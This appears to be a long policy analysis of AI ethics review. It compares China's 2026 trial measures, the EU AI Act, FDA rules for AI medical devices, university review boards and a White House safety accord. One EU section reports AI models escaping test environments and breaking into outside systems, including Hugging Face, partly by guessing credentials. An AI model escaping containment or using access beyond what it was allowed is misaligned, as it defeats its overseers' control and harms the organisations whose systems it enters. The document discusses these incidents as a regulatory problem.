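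Software can take over some of the routine work. Liu Yao, who heads the research office at a hospital in Hefei, told 张 that an AI system can flag discrepancies before an application reaches the committee, such as a study plan that mentions 20 participants when the consent form mentions 200. Liu Yao says experts must still judge whether the benefits justify the risks and whether vulnerable people have enough protection, and must follow the study after approving it. These methods make better use of good reviewers but don't increase their number. If few people can judge a companion's effects on adolescents, requiring every company to hold four reviews may give those people more work than they can do well.

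### Whose ethics, and why not the courts

Competent reviewers may still disagree about what is right. One might reject an AI romantic companion for adults as degrading, while another might defend it as a private choice. Yang and Du describe a related problem, digital ethics shopping, in which a company chooses or modifies an ethical standard to justify what it already does. They argue that this is easier in AI than in environmental policy, where people at least agree that the environment deserves protection.

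The choice of reviewers can decide which values count. Yang and Du report that the European Commission group that wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI included only four ethicists, while most of its 48 other members came from research institutions and industry. The group's original draft contained absolute prohibitions, including a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but the final version left them out. Adding ethicists would not be enough to represent everyone affected. Zhang Daqing, a historian of medicine at Peking University, tells 张 that older people and those with little access to digital technology are excluded from making the rules for medical AI.

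Without review, companies would still make value judgements about their products. If no committee decides whether an AI companion may discourage a user from leaving, a product manager will, perhaps without noticing that the choice is ethical. Reviewers can at least record the reasons for a decision so that others can challenge them. Reviewers should not impose their own tastes, however. They have a much stronger case for refusing a companion that deceives its users than one that merely offends the committee. International human rights standards, which some researchers discussed by Yang and Du favour, offer a common starting point, although they don't settle every question about flattery or friendship.

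Liability is an alternative that doesn't require reviewers to agree in advance. If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, each can look for the cheapest effective precaution, and harmless products reach the market without delay. Courts can also deal with harms that no committee predicted.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why liability alone may not deter harm enough. Injured people may not sue, and the company may be unable to pay. Suppose a product will cause $10 million of harm, but the company has only a one in ten chance of having to pay for it. Its expected bill is $1 million. A precaution that costs $2 million and prevents the harm would benefit society, but the company would save money by skipping it. A court could multiply the award by ten to make up for the cases in which companies don't pay, but a start-up with $5 million can't pay $100 million.

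Several of these harms are unlikely to lead to lawsuits. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software misjudged her, and someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends may not blame a chatbot. The false police tip caused too little damage for a lawsuit to be worth much. Compensation also can't undo a death. Shavell concluded that liability and advance regulation should often work together, which seems right here. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company reason to take its reviewers seriously, and the review record can help a court establish what the company knew.

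### When the stages keep changing

杨 and colleagues reject the idea that governing a system throughout its life means submitting every stage to ethics review. They think this misunderstanding still treats ethics mainly as a set of rules. Even if a system passed every review, they argue, reviewers might miss people's growing dependence on it or the concentration of power in the company that controls it.

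Their complaint that a linear sequence doesn't suit changing models is a good objection to a fixed review schedule. A company that reviews its AI companion at launch and then once a year could add memory, voice and a romantic persona between reviews, completely changing its users' experience without breaking any rules.

But a company can hold a review whenever a product gains a new ability, reaches a new group of users or produces a worrying result in monitoring, rather than on a fixed schedule. 杨 and colleagues include a similar feature in their speculative alternative for relations between people and superintelligent machines. Their "dynamic contract" would monitor for ethical friction and suspend any conflict until people had discussed it and reached a decision.

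### Review at every stage, or testing plus monitoring

All four premises hold up in some form, though the one about developers needs narrowing. Together they strongly support testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. For many products, those two steps may be enough. A tool that suggests titles for holiday albums doesn't need committee review at every stage, because its likely harms are small and its maker can correct them quickly.

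However, neither testing nor monitoring gives anyone the duty to act on the evidence. Suppose monitoring shows that 2% of an AI companion's users have become severely dependent on it, and that these users provide a large share of its income. If the product manager's bonus depends on that income, the manager has a conflict of interest that more data won't remove. Someone else needs the authority to restrict or withdraw the product.

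The same reasoning supports an earlier review when a decision would be hard to reverse or could harm people before launch. Such decisions include building a product around children's attachment, collecting intimate conversations and letting an experimental agent use the live internet, but not routine code changes. The argument therefore supports allowing review at any stage, with the number of reviews depending on the product's risks, but not requiring review of every product at every stage.

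It is uncertain how much harm the additional reviews would prevent, because none of this evidence compares similar products with and without them, and a committee may review a badly configured test and still approve it. The argument is most convincing for decisions where a mistake could seriously hurt someone before monitoring detects it.

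## China's 2026 measures for AI ethics review

China has a procedure for ethics review of AI that begins before a project starts and continues after its approval. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other government bodies adopted it as trial measures on 20 March 2026 and published them on 2 April. The Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院物理研究所) has reprinted the official text, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has an unofficial English translation. Article 3 requires anyone whose AI work the measures cover to apply ethical requirements throughout the process, but none of the detailed articles makes the launch of a product a reason for review.

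### Where the measures came from

In September 2021 a national committee on AI governance issued ethical norms, which the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). The norms offered guidance to people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. They counted operating and selling AI products as supply, so they explicitly covered commercial products.

MOST's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) then set general rules on ethics review for all of science, including medical trials, animal experiments and AI. The 2026 measures take most of their procedure from these rules, and Article 35 applies the general rules to anything the measures leave out. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) describes the 2026 measures as China's first dedicated regulations of their kind, but some AI projects already needed review.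 The 2023 list included, in almost the same words, the three kinds of AI project that now need a second review by outside experts.

In August 2025, the government asked for comments on a draft, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The final version kept the draft's structure but changed several duties.

### One application, from plan to decision

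The measures cover AI research, technology development and other activities in mainland China that may create ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A companion chatbot for teenagers probably qualifies, because lonely teenagers could become dependent on it. Under MOST's general rules, the company developing the chatbot first assesses the risks itself. The project leader then applies for review if the project falls within the scope, so a company that underestimates the risks may never apply.

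Article 9 makes the company responsible for managing its own reviews. Whether it must have an ethics committee depends on the general rules, which require one if an organisation works in a field such as AI or medicine and its research involves ethically "sensitive" areas, a term neither text defines. Geopolitechs therefore overstates the duty when it reports that all companies developing AI must set up a committee.

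A committee needs at least seven members, including people of different genders and people from other organisations. The 2026 measures also require experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support the decision. At a meeting of five, approval takes four votes, so two members can block it.

A start-up with five employees would struggle to fill such a committee, but it can apply to a service centre instead. Provincial authorities and national ministries may set up these centres within existing organisations, with full-time staff who offer review, training and advice. Companies whose committees aren't capable of reviewing a project must use a centre, as must developers who don't belong to any organisation.

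To apply for review, the project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan describes the project's aims, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, and expected product and users. Reviewers could learn at this stage that the company intends to train the companion on teenagers' private conversations. The risk assessment must include measures for monitoring risks and a plan for emergencies.

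Article 15 lists questions for reviewers under six headings. On human well-being, reviewers consider whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. On fairness, they examine how the company selects training data, whether its algorithms are reasonably designed, and what it does to prevent bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation". A delivery app that sets its couriers impossible deadlines might be an example of such exploitation.

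To assess controllability, reviewers check whether the system can handle unexpected conditions, whether users can intervene in its basic operation and whether the company has a plan for continuous monitoring. The other areas they review are transparency, privacy and accountability. Accountability depends largely on logs that record the data, algorithms and models in enough detail to trace a problem to its source.

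Article 15 doesn't set a pass mark for these points. Reviewers of a hiring tool have to ask what the company does about bias, but they have no threshold for judging a selection ratio of, for example, 0.70. The company must describe its testing methods but doesn't have to achieve a particular result. In *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, 刘垠 (2026) reports a similar complaint about science ethics in general from Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Jiang told a conference in November 2026 that the field lacks action rather than consensus, and that its principles are hard to apply because they come without concrete measures.

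The committee or service centre has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, send it back for changes and another review, or refuse it. It can extend the deadline in complicated cases. The official Chinese text requires the revised project to be reviewed again, but Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification", which would let the company make the changes and proceed without another review.

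A company that disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same body, which must decide again within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient. Parents and users have no equivalent right to appeal an approval, though the general rules allow anyone to report a violation.

The procedure varies with the risk and the urgency:

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Usual time limit |
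|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects within the scope | At least five committee members | 30 days |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes that don't worsen the balance of risk and benefit, or follow-up without major changes | At least two members chosen by the chair | 30 days |
| With second review | Projects on the government's list | The committee, then outside experts | 30 days for each |
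| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee | 72 hours, or 36 hours for the stage before a second review |

A simplified review becomes a general one if the reviewers disagree, have doubts or reach a negative conclusion. One member's doubts are therefore enough to send the project to a full meeting, but only if the chair chose that member as a reviewer. Service centres can follow the same procedures.

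### The second review by outside experts

Some projects also need a review by government-appointed experts. This requirement covers the development of human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, and of algorithms, apps and systems that can mobilise or guide public opinion. It also covers highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks.

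An ordinary hiring tool doesn't clearly fit any of these descriptions, although it can affect whether someone earns a living. The companion chatbot may strongly affect a teenager's emotions, but the measures don't define "human–machine integration," which could suggest a device connected to the body. The drafters probably had more than implants in mind, since the 2023 list has a separate entry for clinical studies of invasive brain–computer interfaces. Still, without a definition, two committees could reasonably classify the same chatbot differently.

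If the companion is on the list, the company applies for the second review after its own committee has given preliminary approval. Enterprises owned by the central government apply to the relevant ministry, and private companies to the provincial authority. Under MOST's general rules, the review panel includes at least five leading experts in the field, along with specialists in subjects such as ethics and law. Members of the company's committee can't take part. The panel approves or disapproves by a two-thirds majority of all its members, and the company's committee bases its final decision on that opinion.

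The panel mostly checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, so a second review needn't involve a new test of the chatbot. The general rules also require experts to consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science and technology. A project's usefulness to industry may therefore count in its favour, even in a review meant to catch mistakes by a company's own committee.

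Article 26 allows a company to skip the second review if its project is already subject to registration, filing or official approval that includes ethical requirements. The company still needs the committee's approval. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, an explanation by MIIT's science and technology department (2026), presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. It could apply to many public-facing products, because China already requires filings for some recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media. How much protection is lost depends on how carefully the officials handling those filings examine ethics.

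### Follow-up, registration and penalties

After approval, the project leader must report changes in ethical risk, and the committee must carry out follow-up reviews, normally at least once a year, or every six months for projects on the list. Under the general rules, reviewers check whether the company has changed its plan, whether its precautions are in place and whether the risks have changed. They can suspend or end the project. For a listed project, a major change in risk requires a new ethics review and a new application to the outside experts.

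Follow-up matters because a company may not follow its approved plan. Liu Junrong, the medical ethics specialist whom 张 interviewed, warns that review alone can't put ethics into practice, since researchers still have to follow the approved plan in substance as well as form. A yearly visit might reveal that the developers of a companion chatbot never built the promised crisis procedure, but by then the chatbot could have been talking to teenagers for eleven months.

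The company registers its committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and registers each listed project within 30 days of approval. By 31 March each year it also reports on the committee's work and on its listed projects. Projects outside the list don't need individual registration. The rules require committees to make their procedures public, but not their decisions.

The measures set no fines of their own, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. Article 32 instead refers violations to existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The general rules list offences such as starting a project without the required approval, exceeding what reviewers approved and obtaining approval by fraud. Reviewers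 can also face penalties for abusing their power or neglecting their duties. However, the organisation that did the work has the main responsibility for investigating violations internally, which may not reassure someone who suspects that the company ignored its ethics committee.

### What changed from the draft

The most worrying change is that the final measures refer only to risks from a system's expected application, whereas MIIT's draft required a company to assess the risks of the system's intended use, misuse and abuse. The companion's developers would therefore have no explicit duty to consider that a pupil might use it to write abuse aimed at a classmate. Reviewers can still ask about such cases, but they may have to think of them themselves.

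Other changes strengthen the measures. Privacy is now a separate heading for review, and reviewers must consider the standards for choosing training data, whereas the draft called for complete and diverse data. Applicants must also describe how they will monitor risks. The final text prohibits a service centre from conducting both the first and second reviews of the same project, so that it cannot check its own work.

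The draft required organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to have a committee, which might have excused a company that hadn't hired suitable people. The final version drops that phrase and relies on the general rules, so the duty depends on how sensitive the work is. For penalties, the draft cited only the law on scientific progress. The final version adds the three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The government left the list for second review essentially unchanged.

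### Whether a launch or an update triggers review

The measures cover commercial product development. The second-review list includes apps as well as algorithms, and applicants have to describe the product they expect to make. A company that builds an AI companion on another developer's model therefore probably has to consider review, even if it never trains a model itself.

It is less clear whether the launch needs its own review. Article 2 covers research, technology development "and other activities", and the Chinese character for "and other" (等) can either leave a list open or close it. An official who wanted to include a launch could rely on the open reading. But every entry on the second-review list concerns research and development, and no article mentions release or sale as an occasion for review. The drafters could have borrowed wording from the 2021 norms, which named operation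 and sale. SESEC describes the measures as embedding review in both development and deployment, a description that fits the aim in Article 3 better than the procedure in the later articles.

An update is more likely than a launch to trigger review. If a company adds a romantic persona to an approved AI companion, it changes the plan and possibly the risk. The project leader should report the change, and the committee can order a new review. A smaller change may qualify for the simplified procedure. But the measures don't define when a project ends, so a company could argue that its approved development project ended at launch and that later updates are part of ordinary operation.

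A follow-up review is also weaker than a review point, because work continues unless the committee stops it. If the company doesn't report its updates, the committee may not learn of them until the next follow-up. Changes to the business terms are even less likely to reach reviewers. For example, a subscription that charges more for affection could exploit lonely users even if the company develops no new technology.

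Other Chinese rules apply more directly to services on the market. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), providers must file recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and carry out a security assessment. The same rules require a mode for minors that limits content and time. The lawyers also list 2026 measures on services that imitate human interaction, a category that seems to fit the companion well.

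Geopolitechs reports that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. That would make review a condition of launching some products, but the 2026 measures contain no such requirement. Together with the general rules, the measures require approval before covered work starts and further checks while it continues. They fall short of full-process review because a company can launch a product without asking its reviewers again.

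### The pilot cities

MIIT began a pilot programme in May 2026 to find out how the measures work in practice. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the pilot would start in provincial-level regions that already had national AI pilot zones. Xinhua also describes emotional dependence and algorithmic discrimination as increasingly prominent risks. Article 15 doesn't mention dependence by name, so reviewers could learn from the pilot how to examine it.

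SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes the terms of the pilot, which ran from 1 June to 30 November. Provincial authorities had until 20 May, eleven days after MIIT issued its notice, to submit plans and nominate one or two cities each. The cities were to review real AI projects using existing guidelines on ethical risk and generative AI, and to send organisations without a committee to a local service centre. Provincial authorities were to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects. The programme as a whole was to produce more than five standards, a database of risk cases and technical tools for reviewers.

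MIIT planned to check progress every month and receive a summary report from each city at the end. Cities that did well would get publicity and preferential treatment in policy and funding. These rewards may encourage officials to take an unfamiliar task seriously. They also give cities a reason to report many completed reviews and few problems, unless MIIT gives credit for refusals and for mistakes that reviewers caught.

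There are no traceable public results from the participating cities so far, which is unsurprising because the pilot ended less than a week ago. MIIT said at a government press conference on 26 August that it was organising ethics review and services in several cities (姜慧梓, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). 姜慧梓's report doesn't give the number of applications, refusals or products changed. MIIT also said that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, but that total covers AI in general and is not a result of the pilot.

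### Early correction and shared reviewers

Supporters of the measures can point out that the application comes early. A committee could object to training a hiring tool on past managers' ratings while the company still has time to find better data. But reviewers would have to recognise the problem from a written plan, because there may not yet be a product to test.

The measures also address the problem that small firms can't afford in-house review. A service centre can spread the cost of specialists over many clients, and its staff gain experience from each one. Article 18 allows organisations working together to accept one another's reviews, and under Article 5, small companies are to receive more support. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the government also wants to promote shared datasets for ethics review and general tools for assessing and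 auditing risk.

In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, Yao (2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an expert on the industry, who calls the measures an important extension and improvement of China's system of science ethics. The article appeared in a state newspaper soon after the measures were published, so it's better evidence of the government's hopes than of how reviews are going. Those hopes seem reasonable for small companies, at least if the centres have enough qualified staff, but the measures don't specify how many staff a centre needs or what it may charge.

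### Independence, competence and politics

A company committee reviews the company that provides its offices, staff and budget. Article 9 requires effective measures to protect the committee's independence, and the general rules require outside members and the handling of conflicts of interest. But these provisions don't give outsiders a majority or protect an employee who votes against a profitable product. A service centre is more independent of the company, but a centre that competed for clients might also hesitate to refuse them approval.

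澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026) reports that the social media company Soul set up a committee on AI ethics and governance in June, as AI increasingly keeps young people company on social platforms and influences their decisions. A committee close to a companion product may understand those relationships well, but may find them hard to limit if the company earns money from the time people spend in the app. Setting up a committee does not show that it has ever stopped or changed a product.

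Ethics committees vary in competence, and this is a particular risk here because the criteria are so broad. Two similar AI companions could receive different decisions depending on where their developers applied, since one committee might ask for a four-week trial of emotional dependence while another accepts a paragraph about user well-being. Common standards could reduce these differences. The Chinese society for science and technology ethics, which 刘垠 reports was founded in November 2026, plans to work on guidelines, standards and training.

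The criteria are also political. Both the draft and the final version include "public order" among the risks that bring a project under review, and both require a second review for systems that can mobilise public opinion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the draft, says in its summary that the reviews confirm that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party, though neither version uses that wording.

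Some concern about such systems is justified, because a chatbot could manipulate millions of voters or spread panic during a flood. But the same category could include an app that helps residents organise against a polluting factory. Reviewers who treated that app as a threat to public order would be protecting officials from the people it serves. Political loyalty isn't among the six headings in Article 15, so how often this happens can't be judged from the text alone. Outsiders would need published decisions, with reasons, to tell whether a review prevents manipulation or suppresses criticism.

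Published decisions would also help show whether the measures have any effect. The national platform should already hold yearly reports from committees set up under the 2023 rules, but there appears to be no public count of how many AI projects those committees refused or sent back.

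## How European, medical and university rules divide up review

China's measures are strictest before a project starts and weakest at launch. The European Union's AI Act does nearly the opposite, exempting most research and applying its main duties to products that a company sells or puts into use. American medical regulators also focus on the point of sale, while university review boards examine research and rarely review products.

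### High-risk systems in the European Union

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices and machinery. Others are stand-alone systems in listed fields, including employment, education and credit. A hiring tool that filters job applications is high-risk, but a companion chatbot normally isn't, even if its users become attached to it. The Act does ban AI that exploits people's age or other vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. Apart from these rules, the chatbot's maker has almost none of the duties that the hiring tool's maker has.

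The maker, which the Act calls the provider, has to manage risks for as long as the product exists. Article 9 requires it to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them, and repeat the process when data from real use reveals new risks. It has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, a duty that China dropped from its final text. The provider must also test the product before launch against measures and pass marks that it sets itself in advance. A company could decide that a selection ratio of 0.70 is good enough for its hiring tool, but it would have to justify calling the remaining risk acceptable.

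The next step is conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider checks its own documentation and quality controls, signs a declaration and registers the system. An outside body takes part only for some biometric systems and for products whose own laws already require one, as with many medical devices. Self-assessment means that someone at the company has to sign at a definite point, and the signature can be used against the company later, but the person who signs may work for the manager who wants to launch the system.

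An update requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that described its monthly retraining in advance can keep retraining without a new assessment. If it starts selling the hiring tool as a way to decide whom to dismiss, it has to assess the tool again.

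The Act requires some customers, rather than the maker, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The assessment describes how they will use the system, who may be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee it and how anyone can complain. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, according to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services and housing among the public services. A town council that buys the hiring tool therefore has to do the assessment, but a supermarket chain doesn't, even if it uses the same tool on fifty times as many applicants. The council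 must notify the authorities of the results but doesn't have to wait for approval.

After launch, the provider collects and reviews experience from real use to tell when the product needs correcting. It must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count even when nobody is physically hurt. But discrimination by a hiring tool will rarely look like an incident, because it shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions by group. The employer may hold the data for that comparison, while the provider has the duty to report. Authorities that learn of a problem can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall the system.

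None of this applies to the hiring tool yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment passed in July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review notes that the stand-alone rules would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national arrangements for assessing conformity, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. That is a fair reason, since a company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. But the delay has a lasting effect, because the Act's transitional rules mostly exempt systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly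 or unless public authorities use them. Providers therefore have some reason to launch shortly before the duties begin.

### Research, and tests that get out

The AI Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, provided the work obeys other EU law. A laboratory could therefore study which displays of affection keep teenagers talking to a chatbot and have no duties under the Act, though data protection law would still limit its use of their conversations.

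The EU AI Act's exemption for work before release does not cover "testing in real world conditions". *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* warns that the lines between laboratory and real-world testing, and between scientific and commercial aims, are often blurred, which leaves room for misuse. For instance, a company might describe a trial run with 500 real applicants as research.

The Act does provide for review of planned trials of this kind. A provider that wants to try a high-risk hiring tool on real applicants before launch has to submit a plan to the national authority, obtain the applicants' informed consent and make sure that it can reverse the tool's decisions. The trial can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. In countries whose law permits it, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Any ethics review that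 national law requires for such a trial still applies, but the Act doesn't add one of its own.

Accidents are harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google's Gemini model similarly got into three companies' systems after guessing credentials. The legal dispute over these incidents concerns a different part of the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August.

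Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays this remark from Euronews, along with an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

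The Commission gave Soares a broader interpretation, saying that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. This is consistent with the official's position only if the duties exist during testing but the Commission chooses not to enforce them, or if they bind a developer only once it has at least one model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market" that are hard to apply to an escaped test model.

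Models that a company never intends to sell make the gap more serious. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, by OpenAI's account, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš argues that such models may still fall under the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may not be reportable.

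Scannell's reading fits the wording of the law better. The exemption covers the activity of testing, and the exception for real-world conditions describes a planned trial of a system's intended purpose, so it doesn't describe an escape. But the Commission's reading better serves the law's purpose, because Scannell's would protect a developer with a badly sealed laboratory as much as a careful one. A formal case might settle the matter. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, with possible fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

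Even if the Commission won, the result would mostly be punishment after the damage, and nobody would have to examine a dangerous test before it began. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that it matters more which powers could prevent the next incident. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until developers had fixed the safety problems.

### Medical devices

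The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell most AI medical devices above low risk. Companies usually have to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. New kinds of moderate-risk device take another route, and the riskiest devices need the strongest evidence of safety and effectiveness. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, mostly for reading medical images. Comparing a device with its predecessor keeps the process fast, but it also means the device may go on sale without a trial on patients if the older one did.

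Normally a company has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is a heavy burden if it keeps retraining its software. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance, through what it calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

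1. a description of each planned change;
2. a protocol for making it, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided each new version catches at least 90% of strokes in a test set the developers haven't seen and does no worse than the old version in any age group. Only a version that meets both conditions can be released without another application. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

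The FDA thus reviews a plan for making updates instead of every update. One decision can cover a year of releases, which answers much of the complaint that repeated review is too slow for software. The weakness is that a plan can test for the wrong thing. If a companion chatbot's plan tested only crisis referrals, an update that made the chatbot more possessive would pass easily.

The FDA never reviews most companion chatbots, because device law depends on a product's intended use. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device. The same chatbot sold as a friend generally isn't, although a depressed teenager may use both in the same way. How the maker advertises the product can therefore determine whether an outside reviewer sees it. The FDA's criteria also don't cover every ethical problem, since a safe and effective device can still come with a contract that exploits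 patients.

Manufacturers of devices on sale must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, generally within 30 days. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's main database of such reports for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the system was insufficient for judging whether the devices were safe and effective. Incident reports work better for a pump that breaks than for a model that grows slightly less accurate as a hospital's patients change, because no single patient's result reveals the decline.

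Recalls give a rough idea of which faults get noticed. Lee and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 had 182 recalls between them, and that about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. So review before sale missed some faults that soon appeared in use. The lack of recalls for the other 890 devices doesn't show that they worked well, because nobody may have checked some of them.

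### University review boards

In the United States, an institutional review board can block a federally funded study on people, and the university can't overrule it. European conformity assessors mostly lack this power. A board has at least five members, including someone from outside the sciences and someone with no other tie to the institution. It reviews riskier studies at least once a year, but since 2019 many low-risk studies haven't needed yearly review. Clinical trials of medical devices also need a board's approval, so these devices are reviewed during research as well as at launch.

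The boards review research for the safety of participants. Under federal rules, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a trial like Kirk and colleagues' four-week study of chatbot warmth can ask whether participants understand what they are agreeing to and what happens if one becomes distressed. It isn't supposed to reject the trial because a company might use the results to keep millions of lonely people online. Researchers who work only with existing conversations that can't be traced to anyone may not need board review.

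The usual defence of this limit is that a board with a wider remit could block research because its members disliked where the findings might lead. One board might object to a study of whether police stops are discriminatory, and another to a study of whether a welfare programme works. Knowing about consent forms also doesn't give board members any special ability to forecast a technology's social effects. These are good reasons for caution, but the rule is lopsided because it lets a board count the importance of the expected knowledge as a benefit while leaving out the harm that the same knowledge could do.

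Stanford University tried to fill the gap with its Ethics and Society Review, without changing the boards. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues described the review in the journal *PNAS* in 2021. Researchers who apply for a grant from a participating programme write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty members from different disciplines reads the statement and may respond with questions or advice. The researchers can't receive the grant until they have completed the process.

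In its first year the panel worked with a Stanford programme for AI research and reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for small "seed" grants. It sent ten of these back for further discussion, three of them more than once, and eventually approved every proposal. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, people being left out of the research plan, misuse of the results, and unrepresentative data.

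All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. There were only about 26 answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is 37% to 77%. The scheme was also run by the respondents' colleagues and controlled their funding, which may have made their answers more favourable. Still, even 37% would be a decent result for a short statement and a conversation, if the changes were real. Nobody appears to have published a later study that checks this by following the projects or comparing them with similar projects that had no review.

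The panel has no leverage over researchers once they receive their funding, or over a company that pays for its own research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Grok's maker xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives everyone's reports.

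The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed some, though none for the auditors to finish their work. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to hold a meeting of the board committee by then.

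The commitments are voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing them, and that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The commitments still set dates that outsiders can use to check on the companies, and it will be hard for a company to hide that it has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day.

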